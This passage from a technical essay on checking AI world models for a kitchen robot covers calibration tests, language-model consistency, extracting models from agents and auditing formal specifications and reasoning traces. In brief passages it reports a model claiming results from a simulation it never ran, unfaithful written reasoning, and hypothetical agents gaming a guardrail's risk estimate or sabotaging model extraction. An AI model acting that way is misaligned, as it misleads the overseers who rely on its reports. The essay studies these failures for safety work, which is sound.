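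The most direct check compares the network with the exact posterior, as Deleu and colleagues did for graphs of five variables. This works only on problems where a computer can find the exact posterior, which makes the network unnecessary. For larger problems, statisticians often use *simulation-based calibration*, which requires a prior and a simulator but no exact posterior. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*.

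Suppose a network has learned to infer a kitchen's slip rate from a record of the robot's crossings.

1. Draw a slip rate from the prior.
2. Simulate a record of crossings in a kitchen with that slip rate.
3. Give the network the record, and draw 99 slip rates from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the 99 are lower than the rate from step 1. This gives a rank from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat 2,000 times and plot how often each rank occurs.

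If the network's posterior is exact, each rank should occur about 20 times. Given the record, the true rate and the 99 draws then come from the same distribution, so the true rate is equally likely to take any place among them. If the ranks in the plot pile up at both ends, the posteriors are too narrow, so the network is overconfident. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, and too many high ranks mean the network underestimates the slip rate.

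A network can pass this test and still be badly wrong about a particular kitchen. Suppose its posteriors are useless in steamy kitchens, which make up one in 1,000 of the simulations. Only about two of the 2,000 runs involve steam. Even if both produce the top rank, that rank will occur about 22 times instead of 20, and chance alone often produces counts from 9 to 32. Talts and colleagues state that the method guarantees nothing about any single observation.

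A network that ignored its data would pass too. If it always returned the prior, the true rate and the 99 draws would still come from the same distribution, so the plot would be flat. But the network would put the chance of a slick floor at 10 per cent even after the robot had slipped, when the correct figure is about 96 per cent. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of what to rank affects which errors the test can find. Ranking the slip rates by how probable each makes the record would reveal this network's error, because the true rate tends to make the record more probable than rates drawn from the prior.

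In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose a more targeted version of simulation-based calibration that checks whether the inference works given the observed data. One of their three case studies is a neuroscience model with a neural amortized posterior. A robot gets new data all the time, so it would have to keep repeating the check.

### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

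Scientists already use neural posteriors to fit simulators to data, and Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested how far to trust them in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* They measured coverage, which is how often a region that should contain the true value with, say, 95 per cent probability actually contains it. They tested seven methods, five of them neural, on seven problems, including epidemics, queues and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. Training used between about 1,000 and 131,000 simulations.

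Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worst with few simulations, but running many didn't guarantee adequate coverage. The problems were small, with at most three unknown quantities to infer, and Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse results in larger ones.

Amortized networks performed better than methods that fit one posterior at a time. They were also much easier to check, because one trained network can process thousands of test cases. Evaluating an amortized method took around 200 processor-days on average, compared with 2,800 for the others.

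Some repairs are simple. Averaging five independently trained networks gave higher coverage than a typical single network did, although some ensembles were still overconfident. Engineers can also recalibrate an amortized network after training. If its 95 per cent regions contain the truth only 88 per cent of the time, and its 99 per cent regions do so 95 per cent of the time, they can report the 99 per cent regions as 95 per cent regions. Both repairs improve average coverage, so the error in the steamy kitchen case could remain.

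*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) revisits these results and still treats perfect posteriors as unattainable. It recommends avoiding overconfidence as far as possible, because wrongly excluding a true hypothesis harms science more than failing to exclude a false one. This is a sensible aim for safety too, since a posterior that is too wide will usually give rare dangers too much weight rather than too little, though this will lead to some cancelled deliveries.

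All of these tests assume that the simulator is right, so misspecification would come on top of the errors they found.

### TabPFN and the limits of its prior

Prior-data fitted networks have done well on real data. One such network, TabPFN, was trained on about 130 million artificial datasets, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). *SelectPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN is competitive with tuned gradient boosting on small and medium tables. Gradient boosting is a strong conventional method that has to be fitted to each table separately.

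This is good evidence that amortized prediction is useful, but not that TabPFN's probabilities equal the exact posterior predictive, which nobody can compute for a prior that rich. A network could also score well on a benchmark while departing from the posterior in ways that rarely affect the score.

The network's behaviour on unfamiliar data depends on its prior. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites Nagler's theoretical result that architectural symmetries, such as ignoring the order of the rows, don't alone guarantee that a network's answers approach the truth with more data if the task differs from those in training. *SelectPFN* cites a proof that more data need not remove the prior's influence.

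For causal questions, this influence can produce what *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls prior-induced confounding bias. Suppose parents mostly use the robot when the child is asleep. The robot's crossings then lead to few burns, even if the robot is clumsier than a parent. A correct analysis would compare the robot with a parent only when the child was in the same state. If such strong selection was rare in the artificial training data, the network might correct for it only partly and make the robot look safer than it is. Exact Bayesian inference with the same prior could produce a similar error, so longer training wouldn't necessarily remove it.

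### Consistency tests of language models

Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model as a first step, so it matters whether language models give consistent probabilities. An early test used the *martingale property*. After ten recorded crossings, the predicted chance of a slip should be the same for the 11th crossing as for the 20th, because no new data have arrived. If the model generates crossings 11 to 19 itself and then predicts the 20th, its prediction should, on average, stay the same.

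Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* on models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed the models 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them continue the sequence. Most models stayed close to a Bayesian reference over 25 more tosses, but they drifted from it more often over 100. When the data came from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on a short continuation, and GPT-3.5 failed in other settings. Some models' uncertainty also shrank too slowly as data accumulated.

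Those models are now old, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that tuning models with a self-consistency loss greatly reduced the drift on every dataset tested.

Other researchers look for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 60 per cent to "the floor is slick" and 50 per cent to "the floor is not slick". Someone betting at those probabilities would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the floor is slick and 50p for one that returns £1 if it is not, spending £1.10 to get back exactly £1. A Dutch book exists only if the probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

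In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) applied this method to questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, more than half the sets of answers were inconsistent for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the same questions in a single chat, the inconsistency rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open model. A verifier that sends each query in a fresh chat would therefore get the less consistent answers.

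They also compared models' probabilities with exact posteriors in an invented world of eight protein types and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and every probability needed to apply Bayes' rule. Models that had to answer without reasoning ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the correct protein than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Newer models came close to the exact posterior when reasoning was switched on.

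In a harder version, the sums had no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, but sometimes reported results from one it had never run. Given a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference. Filbry and colleagues conclude that language models with such tools can already handle complex updates. That seems right, but in this test the prompt supplied an explicit probabilistic model, and the language model did the calculation. The result supports using language models for inference in a world model that people can read, but gives much weaker evidence on whether a network's own unstated beliefs form a posterior.

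Consistency also depends on wording. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models to forecast events based on stock returns, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Adding irrelevant details could increase this measure of inconsistency tenfold. An agent that writes its own requests to a guardrail could exploit this by adding details until the estimated risk drops.

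More training on text may not make a predictor's answers consistent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that even a perfect next-word predictor would give inconsistent answers across contexts. In a collection of human writing, the style of a question is evidence about its author, and so about what they will probably say next. A perfect predictor would therefore let the style affect its answer about whether a kitchen floor is slick, even though the style is no evidence about the floor. The paper concludes that only a training term that compares answers across contexts can fix this.

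The theorem doesn't cover the Scientist AI, whose training target is the truth of statements rather than the next word. Bengio and colleagues also want to train the Predictor by removing inconsistencies between its answers, but it is unknown how many would remain.

Tests of a network's internals can be stricter still. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), beliefs read from models' internal activations satisfied four consistency conditions in at most 0.206 per cent of cases. But the conditions had to hold to within one part in 100 million, a tolerance hardly any approximation could meet, so the figure doesn't show whether the violations were large enough to matter.

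### Street maps and orbits

A network can predict well without its answers fitting any single model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily a common test can miss this. In a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full. Yet the program has no information about the board.

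In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between points in Manhattan. The networks' next turns were almost always legal, and one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. They then applied a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, any legal way to continue one is also a legal way to continue the other. The shortest-route network met this condition for only about 10 per cent of the places tested, and a network trained on random wandering met it for 50 per cent.

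The shortest-route network was also fragile. Replacing one turn in 100 with a random legal turn cut the share of valid journeys from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing one in ten cut it to 8 per cent. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the wandering network's routes, they got a tangle of impossible streets and flyovers.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the wandering network and found a much better map than its routes suggested. They could reliably identify almost every junction from the network's activations, and could also identify the next junction for 89 per cent of legal moves. When they edited the activations to place the taxi next to its destination, the network's next turn usually took the taxi there, so the network did use this map.

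They traced the network's illegal turns mainly to errors in how it represented its current junction. The network stores thousands of junctions in overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current junction weakens, the signal for a different one can replace it. The signal was especially weak after at least 60 moves when the destination was still 20 or more moves away. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of one of the tests.

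This overturns the conclusion that the wandering network had no coherent map, but it doesn't explain the weaker shortest-route networks or make the wandering network's output safe to rely on. A verifier might do better to extract the internal map and calculate with that. However, Beckmann and colleagues found the internal map by using the true map to label the junctions, and nobody has such labels for everything that matters in a kitchen.

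Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. When they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, it did poorly. A program that searched for a formula to fit its force predictions found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had the planets' true masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

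The experiment shows that accurate predictions of one quantity don't guarantee sensible answers about a related one. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned nothing general about orbits. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so positions alone give little information about that mass, which the network needed to calculate the force. The network could also predict positions from the shape of each orbit, as Kepler did, without using forces. A safety engineer should still take the result seriously, because a predictor trained on ordinary crossings may have to answer questions about accidents that its training never required it to answer.

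### Recovering a model from a capable agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its choices are enough to reconstruct how its environment works.

The proof shows how to extract that information. Suppose we want to know how often the robot slips on wet tiles. We let it choose between two goals, crossing the tiles 100 times with at most k slips or with more than k. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve, and its first action shows which one it chose. If its choice switches between k = 2 and k = 3, its slip rate must be around 3 per cent. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete table of transition probabilities.

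Let P be a true probability and P̂ the recovered one. Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent gets more reliable or can handle longer goals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model even though their agent failed completely at some goals. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needn't contain such a model.

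This is compatible with the Manhattan results. The taxi networks learned to predict the next turn, and many of their routes failed after detours, so they weren't competent at a wide range of long goals. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a learned Bayesian predictor, which answers questions and has no goals.

The recovered table would be very useful to a verifier because, with its error bounds, it is an interval Markov decision process, which existing tools can analyse. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models this way when AI agents understand an environment better than people do. But people would first have to define the states, and an agent could make the table wrong by deliberately choosing badly, which would break the assumption that it is competent.

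The original theorem requires a fully observable environment and a deterministic agent. Cifuentes (2026) removes both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, although the estimates from randomized agents are less accurate. The assumption that the agent can get from every state to every other is a bigger problem for safety, because it excludes environments where damage can be permanent, such as an injury that scars a child.

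Richens and colleagues also point out that the relative error can be very large for rare events. Suppose the true chance of a burn is one in 100,000. Even for a perfect agent with goals of about 100 steps, the theorem allows an error of 0.045 percentage points, 45 times the true value. This is because "no burns" is the more likely outcome over 100 crossings whether the chance of a burn is one in 200 or one in a million, so the robot makes the same choice in both cases. Reducing the guaranteed error to one in 100,000 would require an agent that can handle goals with about 200,000 steps.

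### Harm estimates far in the tail

The same difficulty affects every kind of network in this section. Even the typical error of 0.02 in Deleu and colleagues' five-variable test would be 2,000 times the kitchen's burn probability limit of one in 100,000. Filbry and colleagues tested each model on only 40 proteins, and they raised every probability below one in a million to one in a million before comparing it with the exact answer. Their close match is therefore no evidence about risks near the kitchen's limit.

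Training also does little to correct errors on rare harms. Suppose the exact posterior probability of a burn is 0.0001 and the network returns 0.000004, which is 25 times too low. On average, this error adds about 0.0002 to the training loss. Returning 48 per cent when the correct answer is 50 per cent adds about 0.0008. The loss therefore penalizes a harmless error on an even bet more than three times as heavily as an error that lets the robot break its safety limit. Engineers can simulate accidents more often and adjust the probabilities afterwards, but only for accidents that the simulator can produce.

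A safer approach is to have the network estimate the probabilities of more common events and then multiply them. Suppose it estimates that the robot slips on 0.34 per cent of crossings, that the child is within reach in 4 per cent of slips, and that the water hits the child in 4 per cent of those cases. The product is about 0.0000054. If each true value is at most 1.2 times its estimate, the true product is at most 0.0000094, which is below the limit.

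Errors of that size are practical to measure. About 30,000 simulated crossings would include roughly 100 slips, enough to check the first estimate to within about 20 per cent. To check the other two, engineers could start further simulations from the moment of a slip. But the calculation covers only burns that begin with a slip.

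## Whether readable models get their errors found

A network's errors are hard to trace to a cause. An explicit model improves on this only if people or their tools find the mistakes in its text. ARIA's plan relies on human reviewers, so it matters how well people read formal texts and how much AI can help them.

### People checking formal rules

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "stay out of this area, and reach the flag within 20 seconds". Participants had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win, whether some obeying plans would lose, or whether no plan could obey them at all. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always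 answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants usually recognized valid rules but failed to notice when rules allowed a loss. In a safety check, missing a possible loss is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree didn't significantly improve scores. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

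The participants were new to the task and did it without software, so trained auditors would probably do better. The experiment also didn't measure the main skill needed to audit a world model. On a small grid with opponents that never move, a program could have searched for a losing plan, and a verifier does the same kind of work once it has a world model. Human auditors have to judge the premises, such as the toy kitchen program's assumption that a child moves at most one pace while the robot crosses a tile. A habit of looking for confirmation would be harmful here too, because an auditor can easily picture a slow child who fits the assumption.

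Researchers have often assumed that formal texts are readable. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed this, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

### Users and auditors

Even a very simple model can mislead people who see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model was a formula that added up amounts for features such as floor area. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

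The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except when participants were warned that the flat was unusual. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat.

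The participants were members of the public who priced one flat after another, so the result applies best to a supervisor who approves a robot's actions one by one. An auditor, by contrast, reads the model in advance and looks for cases in which it will fail. The researchers did this when they designed the experiment, using the visible figure for bathrooms to choose flats that the model would overprice. They remark that a black box would have made this harder. A readable model can therefore help an auditor look for errors, even if it distracts people while they are using it.

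Experts also miss errors when they look for them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element in the result to appear in both lists but didn't require the result to include *all* the shared elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong". Automated tests exposed the gap, along with several other faulty or mislabelled specifications that people had missed.

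### Asking about concrete cases

Reviewers may do better if a tool has them judge particular cases. Lahiri reports on TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they give different outputs, and prompts the user to pick the right output. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on short benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with the tool. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people example plans alongside the rules, or asking them to choose between several sets of rules.

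ARIA's planned tools for showing reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions are based on the same idea. For the toy kitchen program, a tool could change each number in turn, recalculate the risk, and report that the proof of zero risk fails if the child can move two paces per tile. It could then prompt the reviewer to say whether a child can move that fast, and a parent could answer without reading code.

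This method can't reveal a hazard that the program leaves out, such as the child knocking over a pan on the floor. A language model might suggest the hazard, but then finding it depends on whether the language model's output includes it.

### AI as the author and the auditor

AI-written specifications often contain errors that a proof checker can't detect. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a hand inspection of formally verified programs. About 9 per cent of their specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original task.

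Newer models make far fewer mistakes on some tasks. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from mathematics textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87 per cent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 58 per cent as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. The judges also rejected 54 translations by two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a further review found real translation errors in only four. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by the judges, so a system can improve beyond its auditor's ability to check it.

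Specifications for software seem to be harder. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 581 programming problems and asked for formal specifications instead of solutions. The best agent succeeded on 78 per cent. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses issues from real software projects. In one setting, AI auditors rejected between a third and a half of the specifications that models wrote, and in another they rejected nearly two thirds. A hospital or a kitchen is probably more like these projects than like a textbook theorem, because much of what matters isn't in the written description.

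AI auditors are already useful, though their results depend on the method. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested them on 3,234 pairs, each made up of a plain-English requirement and a formal text. They scored each auditor by averaging the share of faithful texts it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. A model that read both the requirement and the formal text scored between 80 and 84 per cent, depending on the formal language.

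Their improved method uses two models. One translates the formal text into English without access to the requirement, and the other compares the translation with the requirement. This raised the scores to between 88 and 93 per cent. When the translator had access to the requirement, the share of faulty texts caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because a model given the intended meaning tends to read it into the text. Human auditors could take the same precaution by having one person describe what the equations imply before reading what their authors intended. Using two models had almost no advantage with the strongest judge tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored between 91 and 95 per cent in a single step.

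Other tests are also encouraging. The audit in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates requirements into logic and checks them with a solver. It caught 249 of 256 errors that researchers had planted, although these may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Fyan* (2026), an AI audit of 300 formal statements seemed to raise 39 false alarms. When the researchers rechecked all the reference labels against one strict standard, the number fell to 10.

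If such rates held for world models, AI could save human auditors a lot of work. Suppose 1 per cent of the 10,000 equations in a hospital model are wrong, and an AI auditor catches 95 per cent of the errors while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the correct equations. People would then have to check only the 590 flagged equations. At six minutes each, that would take 59 hours instead of 1,000, but five wrong equations would remain, and even one could invalidate a safety guarantee.

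A second AI auditor might not remove the remaining errors. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7 per cent of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Much of this agreement reflects correct judgments, but they caution that the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes a stricter check. A language model formalizes a request separately in two very different formal languages, and the system accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This should catch many translation errors. But if the original description of the kitchen leaves out steam, both versions can leave it out and still be equivalent.

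Most of these AI audits compare a formal text with a written description of what somebody wanted. Auditing a world model also requires comparing that description with the world, and high scores on the first comparison are only weak evidence of how well an AI would do on the second. Lahiri makes the related point that only the user can say whether a software specification is right. With a world model, even the user may be wrong about how children behave.

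Outsiders who want to break a model can help find its errors. Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications partly on "hacks", inputs that programming contestants had designed to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that had passed the contests' official tests. An AI judge missed 26 per cent of the failures that the full set of tests caught. Developers can publish a formal world model and invite such attacks. They can do the same with a neural network, but its errors are harder to trace.

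The evidence therefore suggests that an explicit model, written as formal text, lets many people and programs search for its errors and say exactly where they are, but doesn't ensure that anyone will find them.

### Reading a predictor's explanation

The Scientist AI instead gives people a list of statements to read, with the probability it assigned to each. The list helps an auditor find errors only if it reflects what determined the answer. The closest existing evidence comes from language models that write out their reasoning.

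Language models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are old, but newer research has found related problems.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps of a model's reasoning mattered. They stopped the model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, two steps raising the possibility of an error looked almost identical, but one made no difference and the other increased the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. AI judges that read the text were poor at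 identifying the steps that mattered, and special training helped much less with correct solutions than with incorrect ones. Nearly all the problems were mathematical, and the models were small, so larger ones might give different results.

Du and colleagues found influential reasoning steps more often in hard problems than in easy ones, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of stated reasoning to task difficulty. This is a problem for auditors, because most of a household robot's decisions would be routine, and the explanation given for a wrong answer to an apparently easy question might have played no part in producing it.

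Looking inside the network doesn't yet solve the problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave the agents no advantage over reading the conversation alone.

Experiments on the model were more informative. Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers' AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30. Such an investigation costs a dollar or two, and engineers could use the same method on a learned Bayesian predictor. For example, they could add steam to a question about the kitchen and see whether the estimated risk rises. So machines can help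 audit both opaque and readable models.

The Explainer is meant to tie the explanation more closely to the answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that the final figure depends directly on the probabilities of the listed statements, and that training penalizes probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. In the slick-floor example, a reader could check that the listed probabilities combine to give the answer of 0.34 per cent.

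Ordinary written reasoning has no such sum to check. But a correct sum doesn't make the probabilities accurate, and the reader can't tell whether the wording of the question affected them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements. They also consider whether it could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

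Their paper reports no experiments, so the advantage over ordinary written reasoning is untested. Researchers could adapt the test with planted answers by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changed the predicted risk, they could check whether any listed statement, or its probability, accounted for the change.

Even a faithful explanation covers only one answer. If the robot makes 50 crossings a day, it produces at least 50 explanations, and checking one doesn't show that the next is right. A reviewer who finds a wrong number in an explicit model can correct it once for every later crossing, but if the wrong number is in an explanation, the reviewer has to ask engineers to retrain the network and then check whether the same mistake still affects its other answers.
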